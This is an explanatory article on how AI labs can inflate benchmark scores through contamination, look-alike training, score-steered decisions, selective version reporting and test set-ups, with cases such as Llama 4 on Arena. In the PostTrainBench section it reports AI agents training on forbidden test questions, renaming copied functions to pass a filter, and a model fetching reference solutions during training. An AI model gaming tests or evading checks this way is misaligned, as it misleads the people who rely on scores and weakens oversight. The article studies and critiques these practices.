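# Benchmark gaming by AI labs: telling tuned-in scores from general ability, and what training for coding costs elsewhere

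## What a benchmark score measures and what "tuned in" means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A coding benchmark might contain 500 bugs from real software projects. The model proposes a fix for each one, a program runs the project's own tests on the fixed code, and the score is the percentage of fixes that pass. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and for many readers they are the main evidence that the new model is better than the old one. But a developer can raise a score without improving the model in general, or while improving it less than readers would infer from the score. This is called benchmark gaming, or "benchmaxxing" in slang.

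*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 publications on the failings of benchmarks, adopts a definition in which a benchmark combines test data with a metric to represent some task or ability. Evidence is needed to show that a set of 500 repairs represents "coding ability". Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a survey of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half rested on a contested definition of what they measured, or on no definition, and slightly under half came with no published argument or evidence that they measured it. So a score can mislead even when no developer has tuned a model to the benchmark.

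### How a model gets its abilities

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and code, and it gains most of its broad knowledge this way. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then imitates worked examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring by comparing the final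 number with the right one or running the software's tests. No human has to read the answers, so a developer can do this on a huge scale.

An automatic check of this kind is very close to a benchmark's scoring rule. In *Lecture 12* of a course on the later stages of training, Nathan Lambert describes a move towards writing a task environment once and using the same code to train models and to measure them. He also says that labs work to raise their results on about 50 priority tests during development and publish only some of those results at the end. No lab discloses which public benchmarks guided its decisions and which were held out, meaning that the lab could not have used their questions for training or for choosing between versions.

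### What people mean by "benchmaxxing"

"Benchmaxxing" means adding optimisations that affect only benchmark results and have little application in real use, according to a definition Andrew Lamb posted on X in August 2025. The word had reached the American Dialect Society's mailing list by January 2026, when O'Toole (2026) quoted Lamb's definition in *-maxxing*. Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet slang, derives the suffix from "min-maxing", a gaming term for raising the traits a player wants and cutting the others. *looksmaxxing / -maxxing* (2026), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins, traces the suffix's wider spread to a web forum titled "looksmaxing" in June 2015.

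Other definitions are looser. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, a company that sells training data, said in a talk on the AI Engineer site that labs benchmaxx when they train too hard on benchmarks, in ways that depart from what people care about. He said accusations of benchmaxxing usually come after a lab launches a model with many charts and people who try it are disappointed. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognition, defines benchmaxxing as a gain that comes from a benchmark's peculiarities and not from a general improvement.

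These are different accusations. If a developer trains a model heavily on software repair and the model really does get better at it, the developer is innocent under Lamb's definition but possibly guilty under Heiner's. A user's disappointment with a model is weak evidence for any of these accusations, since the user may want something the benchmark never covered.

### Four sources of the same gain

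Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's old model solves 60% of a 500-task coding test and its new one solves 72%. That is 60 more tasks. Luck can account for very little of it: Lambert reports that scores on common benchmarks typically vary by between a fifth of a point and a point and a half when the same model takes the same test again. The 12 points could have come from four places:

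- Better general ability. The new model reasons more carefully or follows long instructions better, and the improvement would also show in work that looks nothing like the test.
- Practice on the type of task. The developer trained the model on thousands of software repairs, none of them from the test.
- Leaked answers. Test questions or solutions, exact or reworded, were in the training data. The technical word is contamination.
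- Changed measuring conditions. The new model had more time, more attempts or a better harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and control software through which a model takes the test.

The tuned-in part of the gain is the part that comes from practice, leaked answers and measuring conditions, whether or not anybody intended it. The three invented companies below have the same headline result, with figures in percentage points.

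| | General ability | Practice | Leaked answers | Conditions | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Company B | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Company C | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 12 |

All three companies announce a rise from 60% to 72%. Those 12 points combine four things: general ability, practice on this type of task, leaked answers and changed test conditions. An outsider can't tell from the total how much each contributed, but more measurements can separate them. If somebody writes new repair tasks of the same type and difficulty and runs them under the old conditions, the leaked answers and the extra time no longer help. Company A's model then scores 71%, Company B's 68% and Company C's 63%. On an unrelated job, such as checking a contract for contradictions, only the gain in general ability should carry over, and the customers of B and C would barely notice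 an upgrade.

Adding the effects is a simplification, because they can overlap. Suppose a model would solve 40 extra tasks with leaked answers alone and 20 with a longer time limit alone, and ten tasks are in both groups. With both advantages it would solve 50 extra tasks, and there is no correct way to divide the ten between them. Still, the invented numbers are plausible in size. Lambert reports that on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, time limits three to five times longer changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 6 to 15 points. Measuring conditions alone could therefore produce all of a 12-point gain.

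### Cheating, practising and choosing what to show

Arguments about a suspicious score tend to run together three complaints that call for different evidence.

Cheating with answers means knowingly training a model on the test's own questions. Finding those questions in the training data, known as contamination, does not prove cheating, because public test questions get copied around the web. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes some leakage as increasingly inevitable when the training text runs to trillions of words and word fragments. Contamination inflates the score whether or not it was deliberate, but an accusation of fraud needs evidence of intent, which the score cannot provide.

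In selective reporting, a developer runs many tests and publishes the flattering results. This doesn't change the model, and every published score can be accurate. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, and found that 63.2% of them were used by only one developer. Cherry-picking would produce this pattern, but so would differences between the companies' products, so the figure shows how much room there is for selective reporting, not how much of it occurs.

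Practising a type of task is the hardest case to judge, because it is also how developers improve models. The mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH come with separate practice questions. Lambert calls these high-quality data and considers training on them rational for a lab that does not track the corresponding benchmark. Software repair is also useful work. A company that wants a model to do it would be foolish not to train for it, and a customer with a backlog of faults gets the repair ability that the score indicated.

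Heavy practice on a benchmark's task makes the score a poorer guide to a model's other abilities. If no model has had special practice, a high score on code repairs probably reflects skills that help in other work too, such as careful reading, planning and noticing one's own mistakes. People rely on this when they take a high coding score as a sign of a cleverer model. But heavy practice can raise the score without improving anything outside the practised task. Similarly, a pupil who has worked through 20 years of past papers hasn't cheated, but their mark is a poorer guide to how they would do in another subject.

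Researchers differ somewhat on where harmless practice ends. Baack and colleagues treat knowledge of a test's methods as the milder form of optimising for it and training on its contents as the severe form. Branford and Kraft are harsher, writing that when developers pick training examples that closely resemble a benchmark's questions, the effect is similar to memorisation. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a model that has learned to repair software can repair software that wasn't in its training data, while a memorised answer is useless for any other question. But practice can gradually become as useless as memorisation outside the test.

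Lebryk and colleagues found a clear case in speech recognition. They tested 11 open models, mainly on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of recordings from the European Parliament. Roughly 3% of the words in its official transcripts are wrong. In one example, a speaker says "Thank you Mr. President", but the transcript has only "Mr. President", so a model that transcribes the speech correctly loses points. The highest-scoring models tended to reproduce the faulty transcript. Some could supply a number after the researchers had silenced it in the recording. Those models had learned to transcribe speech, but they had also learned patterns specific to the benchmark that are of no use to users.

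### Two meanings of "emergent"

People sometimes contrast a tuned-in ability with an "emergent" one, and "emergent" has two meanings. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. This definition, the most common in academic work according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concerns how ability changes with model size.

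In the other sense, an ability is emergent if it appears through general training without anyone aiming for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) comes close to this meaning with the example of a calculator, which is very capable at arithmetic, but only because engineers built in the functions.

An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in the other. Suppose a developer drills models of five sizes on long division and only the largest learns it. The ability is emergent by Wei's definition, even though the developer trained for it deliberately. Now suppose models get steadily better at Welsh as they grow, without anybody having planned it. That ability is emergent only in the sense that it was unplanned. When judging a benchmark gain, where the ability came from matters more than whether it appeared suddenly. A coding gain from general training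 probably comes with gains in other abilities, because the same training affected everything else the model does, whereas a gain from coding drills may be limited to coding. Outsiders can seldom look up where a gain came from, since developers publish little about their training data.

### Why scores drift away from ability

Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Eriksson and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives an example from AI. Researchers selected pretraining text to match a standard group of benchmarks covering world knowledge, common sense and language understanding. The resulting model came top on those benchmarks, but on tasks that had played no part in the selection, the ranking reversed and it fell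 behind. Text selected to match a more diverse set of benchmarks did produce broadly capable models, so the damage came from choosing too narrow a set of benchmarks.

Developers have plenty of reason to tune their models to benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, used to attract customers and investors and to show a model beating its rivals. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Branford and Kraft add that top-scoring models also gain downloads, citations and public trust. But the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which models carry systemic risk, so a developer that wants to avoid that label has a motive to score low. A score from the company selling the model therefore deserves the same caution as any seller's figures, though these incentives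 don't show that a particular company gamed a particular test.

Anyone who sees a score jump from 60% to 72% therefore needs to find out both whether the gain was tuned in and whether the change made the model worse at something else. Answering one question does not settle the other. The speech models gained points by copying faulty transcripts, yet they mostly transcribed other recordings faithfully. A model with a real and general improvement in coding could still write duller prose than the one it replaces.

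## How training can be aimed at a benchmark

Developers can aim a model at a benchmark at every stage of training, from collecting web text to choosing which version to release. Companies keep most of this work secret, so the most detailed public records of it come from an experiment in which AI agents did the training. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, search the web and write files on its own. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small model that had only been pretrained, told them which benchmark to aim for, and examined the logs. The agents used most of the methods described below, including several that the rules forbade. The logs show that these methods are possible and how easy they are to use, but not how often companies use them.

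### Test questions in the training text

A developer that collects web text in bulk will also collect test questions unless it filters them out. Coding tests are especially likely to be collected this way. SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, takes its problems from open-source projects that many developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the leading models the company tested could reproduce the original human-written repairs for at least some tasks.

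Deliberately training on a benchmark takes only a few lines of code. One agent, running on the model MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and repeated them ten times in its training data. A comment in the code described the purpose as overfitting to GPQA.

An honest mistake can have the same result. BFCL tests function calling, in which a model turns a request in ordinary language into a correctly formatted command for another program. Its public copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used that portion for training, and a human engineer in a hurry could easily do the same.

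Benchmark questions that leak into training data can be found by searching the data for their text. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches open text collections for benchmark questions and publishes contamination rates. Outsiders can't search a company's private data, so they have to look for signs of leaked questions in the model's behaviour.

### Reworded questions

Developers often remove test questions by searching for exact matches. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote such a filter while training a model for HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python functions. The filter rejected any text that defined a function with one of over 70 names, such as "has_close_elements". In a different run, Claude Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of copied functions and left their logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged. These copies would have passed the first agent's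 filter because it looked for the exact name followed by a bracket.

It is hard to see an innocent reason for that renaming. But reworded questions also enter training data by accident, because people and models keep writing variations of well-known problems. Claude Opus 4.6 also loaded a public collection of coding exercises that contains problems derived from HumanEval. A developer could download the same collection without knowing where those problems came from. Searching the training data for the benchmark's exact text would not find the reworded questions. The remaining clue is that the model does better on the published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty.

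### Invented practice problems

A developer can also have a model write new problems in the style of a benchmark. This synthetic data need not contain any of the test questions. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 read the files of HealthBench, a test of medical advice, to learn its themes and what its marking criteria rewarded, then wrote training examples to match. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the individual BFCL questions that the model it was training got wrong and generated examples aimed at those errors.

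Rank and colleagues count both as contamination. Once the test has determined what the model practises, its score is no longer an independent check. Teachers also set exercises based on their pupils' mistakes, but they don't normally use the final exam to find those mistakes.

Milder versions happen without much thought. An engineer who asks for "school word problems with one numerical answer" as training data will get something close to GSM8K, the standard test of that kind, whether or not they had it in mind. A model trained on these problems may do well when the layout and topics are familiar, and worse when they change.

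### Question-and-answer data late in pretraining

Towards the end of pretraining, developers commonly use less raw web text and more selected material, such as textbooks, code and solved problems. Material used this late is more likely to have a lasting effect, because later training can erase much of what a model learned early on. If the solved problems look like exam benchmarks, the model is already being trained for those benchmarks before fine-tuning officially starts, though the developer may only want to improve its mathematics.

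An untuned model that is unusually strong on certain tests may be a sign that pretraining was aimed at them. Rank and colleagues tested two untuned models of similar size, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 74.4% on GSM8K and 67.7% on HumanEval, while Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 6.0% and 0.5%. On HealthBench they were almost level, at 21.8% and 23.3%. Many mathematics and coding exercises in Qwen's pretraining would produce this pattern, but so would Gemma formatting its answers in a way the scoring program can't read. Gemma's score of 0.5% on simple Python functions suggests that formatting was a large part of the problem.

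### Reinforcement learning on look-alike tasks

A developer can use a popular benchmark as a template to build thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. For software repair, the developer finds old bugs in other projects and uses those projects' own tests to check the model's fixes.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks like those in PostTrainBench in bulk, so that records of agents working on them can be used to train the next agent. The stated purpose is to build the skill into the model itself, but the training would also be good preparation for PostTrainBench.

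A gain limited to the practised task is a sign that training was aimed at a benchmark. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined models given further training on recorded attempts at SWE-bench tasks. The models improved little or not at all on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, or on a new set of tasks built around Django, a framework for making websites. A lab that trains on many kinds of task at once may get broader gains, so this result should be read only as a warning about narrow practice.

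### Steering by the score

A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without using training data that resembles it. The team makes many decisions during training, including which datasets to use, in what proportions, when to stop, and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) to keep. If the team bases each decision on the same public benchmark score, the model gradually becomes fitted to that benchmark.

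The log of Claude Opus 4.5's work on HumanEval shows this on a small scale. The agent's first training attempt ran out of time. It cut the training data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000, tried again and scored the model at 28.7% on 150 test questions. It then trained on 30,000 examples, got 37.3% and submitted that version. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, built an agent system around this kind of loop and list constructing "benchmark-aligned data" among the required steps.

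Using a test to decide which changes to keep is the easiest way to tune a model to that test by accident, since checking whether a change helped is good engineering. This leaves no evidence in the training data. The only trace is a difference between the model's scores on the tests the team watched and its scores on comparable tests the team didn't watch.

### What insiders have said

Some people who have worked in AI labs have described how training gets aimed at benchmarks, but their accounts come without supporting documents or figures.

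In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, offered two possible explanations for why models do so well on hard tests and then make basic mistakes, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another. One was that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The other was that the people who design the training "inadvertently" take inspiration from the evaluations. He said that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams producing new tasks for reinforcement learning, and that these teams draw on the evaluations because they want good results on release day.

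Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He contrasted this student with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said labs give models even more contest practice than the first student gets, by collecting every contest problem they can find and generating more.

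Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks. Almost all of them have answers that a program can check, he argued, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He wrote that lab teams "inevitably" build training tasks close to the small areas that benchmarks cover, and the model's ability then rises sharply in those areas. He likened this to training on the test set.

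Karpathy and Sutskever both describe practice on tasks similar to those in benchmarks, and neither accuses a particular company of training on leaked answers. Karpathy's line about the test set reads more like a joke about how close the practice has come to that. Both know the field well, but Sutskever was partly passing on what he had heard, and his company's strategy relies on research into better ways of training. Their agreement is good evidence that labs build training tasks with benchmarks in mind, but it gives very little indication of how many points of a given score come from this.

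Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a score is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer recipe for it than for making a benchmark that is meaningful at the frontier.

### What ten hours of training can buy

PostTrainBench provides some measurements of that recipe. Each run pairs one of four small untuned models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with one of seven benchmarks. An AI agent gets ten hours to train the model on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. It has internet access but no starter code or data. It may score its model on the target benchmark as often as it likes, but it may not train on test questions, alter the scoring program or submit somebody else's model. A separate AI judge then inspects the code, and any run it flags gets the untuned model's score.

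In the best-known result, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, where Google's tuned version of the same model scores 67%. An agent also raised another small model, SmolLM3-3B, to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. Rank and colleagues estimate that a single run costs up to about $30 in computing, plus the fees for the agent, while official tuning takes thousands of chip-hours.

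The 89% needs a caveat because it comes from the agent that kept training on the mislabelled BFCL file. Flagged runs get the untuned score, so the judge must have passed the run that reached 89%, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss things. The agent's average on BFCL over all its runs was 30.8%, about what you would get if a third of the runs scored 90% and the rest scored the untuned 1.5%. The finding doesn't depend on this one agent, however. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that in November an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took Qwen3-4B to 93.5% on BFCL, against 84.0% for the official version.

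The agents did far worse than the official models on most other tests. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original experiment, averaged over the four small models. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Tuned by the agent | Official version | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
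| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |

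The agent trained a separate specialist for each benchmark, while the official version of each small model is a single generalist. The generalists still scored higher on average on every benchmark. Narrow gains take little training in function calling, where the model mainly has to learn to produce a command in exactly the right form, but ten hours of training did very little for contest mathematics or creative writing.

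The GPQA row shows how much a score can rise from better answer formatting alone. The questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%. The untuned models score 8.5% because they often fail to give an answer that the scoring program can read. After training they score 25.5%, which is no better than guessing but closes 61% of the gap to the official models.

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raises the untuned models' weighted average from 7.5% to 18.1%. This gain is about two thirds of the best agent's improvement. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach around 30% just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

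Newer agents have narrowed the gap with the official model. In the *TrainExplorer* results for Qwen3-4B, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent averages 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official model. The gap remains wide on creative writing, where the agent scores 13.6% and the official model 49.2%.

Rank and colleagues' experiment shows that someone with one chip and one day can tune a model to beat a large company's on one suitable test. They reasonably expect a model tuned only for BFCL to be less general. But they scored each model only on the test it was tuned for, so we don't know whether the models tuned for function calling got worse at anything else.

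### The argument over GLM-5.2's first place

PostTrainBench is itself a benchmark on which companies compare their agents. In mid-2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. It took first place with 34.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 34.1% and Claude Fable 5 at 30.7%, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

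There are grounds for suspicion about GLM-5.2. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of nine tests, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, and ranked well below Claude Fable 5 in a test of producing business documents. Z.ai trained it specifically on long-running agent tasks and has not disclosed the data. During reinforcement learning, the model also cheated more often than its predecessor, for instance by fetching reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub, so Z.ai added a filter to block such attempts. The design of PostTrainBench may reward that tendency. *To Train or To Game*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that the easiest way for an agent to improve its result is often illegitimate, and that resetting flagged runs only corrects this afterwards. In the original experiment, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs.

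PostTrainBench, however, is much harder to game than a list of questions. An agent has to build a working training process for 28 combinations of model and test, and Epoch AI says on its *PostTrainBench* page that the average therefore reflects broad competence at this kind of work. GLM-5.2 also came second, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.5, on a web development leaderboard that ranks models by human votes and so has no answer key to find. Training on long technical jobs, like training on software repair, is an ordinary way to make a model useful.

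The lead of 0.2 points is too small to support either side. When Rank and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with the same agent, the average had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 4.5 points, depending on the agent. A single flag from the judge can also change the average by more than 0.2 points. If a flag lowers a function-calling run from 90% to 1.5%, an agent with one run per combination loses about 1.7 points overall under the original weights, and an agent with three loses about half a point.

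So GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 were effectively tied, which is still a strong result for a freely available model. The suspicious details could come from a model tuned to this benchmark or from one that is good at long technical work. Rank and colleagues plan to bring in new small models and new target tests over time. If GLM-5.2 kept its place after such a change, the case that Z.ai had tuned it to the old version would be much weaker.

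## How the choice of model version, test set-up and published results raises a score

A company can also raise its published score without changing the model it releases. It can test a special version, try many versions and publish the best result, give the model a better test set-up, or leave out bad results. The best-known case is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released for anyone to download on 5 April 2025.

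### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings, and a win over a strong opponent counts for more. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

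Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. The same sentence attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that Meta had released a different version. The rating was accurate for the experimental version, which nobody could download.

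The Arena responded within days in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). It said Meta had not interpreted the rules as the Arena expected, and should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, and reproduces a post on X that put it in 32nd place.

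Part of the experimental version's advantage came from the length and formatting of its answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that adjusting the Arena's ratings for these moved it from second place to fifth. That is still far above the other version's 32nd place, so length and formatting probably explain only a small part of the difference between the two.

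Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmarks, Heise reported. His denial doesn't conflict with the Arena's complaint, which was about a different version of the model, not leaked answers. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Branford and Kraft call this admitted manipulation. But LeCun is a single source who was critical of much else at the company, and he didn't say which models the team had used for which tests. His remark does suggest that benchmarks other than the Arena were affected.

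A company can make a product look better than any model it has built by reporting scores from different versions on different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 72% on a coding test and 55% on a writing test, while another scores 60% and 70%. If the company publishes 72% for coding and 70% for writing, it has measured both scores honestly, but no customer can get a single model that achieves both.

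### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Meta had tested many versions before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources of Arena data, covering 2 million battles (comparisons between two models) and 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. A developer could withdraw any of these versions without publishing its rating.

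Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest rating inflates a developer's score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 versions, and the Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 rating points, so that a rating is typically about 10 points too high or too low by chance. Any one version has about a 2.3% chance of being rated at least 20 points too high, but there is a 46% chance that this happens to at least one of the 27. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 20 points too high.

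The table gives the average excess, in rating points, for the best of several equally good versions whose chance errors are independent.

| Versions tested | Standard error of 10 | Standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Going from 27 versions to 50 adds very little. Collecting four times as many votes would halve every figure in the table, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

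Singh and colleagues, most of whom work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, tried this on the real site. They entered the same small model twice without telling the Arena. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way (a standard error of about 10), so a 17-point difference is ordinary. This makes the experiment more convincing, because a developer free to choose between the copies would have gained four places by luck. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point difference is harder to explain by chance alone.

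The paper's estimate of how much testing many versions raises a score is less secure. It comes from a simulation, and the paper gives the gain as about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another.

LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, disputed the larger figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the original simulation drew ratings from bell curves whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The table also gives 11 points for 50 versions if the standard error is 5, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for luck alone.

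Much of the remaining disagreement is about versions that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note of the Arena's objections, argues that the simulation confused luck with real differences in quality, and that helping a developer find its best model is one purpose of a benchmark. This is fair if a version that wins more votes is also better for users. Meta's experimental version won votes, but the Llama 4 model that people could download ranked far lower.

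### What a retest removes

Testing the chosen version again with fresh votes removes the luck. Suppose the 27 versions' true ratings typically differ from their average by 10 points, and the standard error is again 10. The best result will then be about 28 points above the average version. On average, half of that lead is luck, so a retest lowers it by 14 points. The other 14 remain because the chosen version really is better at winning votes on the Arena.

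Those remaining points may not reflect any advantage outside the Arena. If a version wins votes by being chattier, new voters with the same tastes will also prefer it. A retest of Meta's experimental version would probably have confirmed most of its high rating. The problem showed only when the Arena tested the version that people could download.

A retest also works only if the old votes no longer count. If a model's rating was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the model then receives 2,000 new ones, the rating will still be between 6 and 7 points too high if the Arena pools all 5,000 votes.

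### Who gets to test, and who gets the data

Singh and colleagues also argued that the Arena favoured large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that big labs submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. In an earlier reply on X, the Arena said that it publishes only the rating of the model a company releases. Willison found that reply disappointing. It doesn't answer the main objection, since a company can still test 27 versions and release whichever one got the highest rating by luck.

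Private testing also gives developers conversations from the site, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained a model further on a fixed amount of material and varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts in the style of the Arena. The Arena data did little to improve the model's performance on the other tasks they examined.

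The Arena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment provides no evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues had pointed to a correlation of 98.6% between the two leaderboards, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of data can tune a model to an Arena-style test, but weaker evidence of how much the model would gain on the Arena itself.

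### The Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026. They still allow developers to test several versions in private, as far as capacity permits. The Arena shares the results privately with the developer, along with conversation data. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every result permanently and to set a public limit on the number of versions tested at a time, for example three, but the rules include neither measure.

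Other parts of the Arena's policy have become stricter. A company that wants a rating to appear before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and the Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. The Arena also keeps a public list of models retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had quietly stopped appearing, when the official list had only 47.

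The Arena now labels a rating "preliminary" if voting began before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough fresh votes have come in. The Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 2025. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. The Arena has dropped early votes at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

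An Arena rating in 2026 is much more likely to be for the model the public can use than it was in April 2025. But a developer can still test many versions there and choose which to release by their ratings, and outsiders can't see how many it tested.

### Tools, time and number of attempts

The test set-up can change a score by more than the choice of version does. This matters most for agents, because they do all their work through a harness. The same model will fix different numbers of bugs if one harness shows it the full error message when a command fails and another cuts the message short.

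Time limits and prompts also affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points from extra time, and the average score of some small untuned models more than doubled when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Differences of this kind lead to accusations that are hard to settle. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter describes how the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concludes that OpenAI gamed the benchmark, though he allows that its changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified. Cuadron's result shows that the two scores were not comparable, but not whether OpenAI chose its set-up to inflate the score or because it thought that set-up measured o1's ability more fairly.

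A gain from a better harness is real for customers who use the same harness. But when a company tests its own model with a carefully adapted harness and a rival's score comes from a plain one, comparing the two is misleading because readers attribute the harness's effect to the model.

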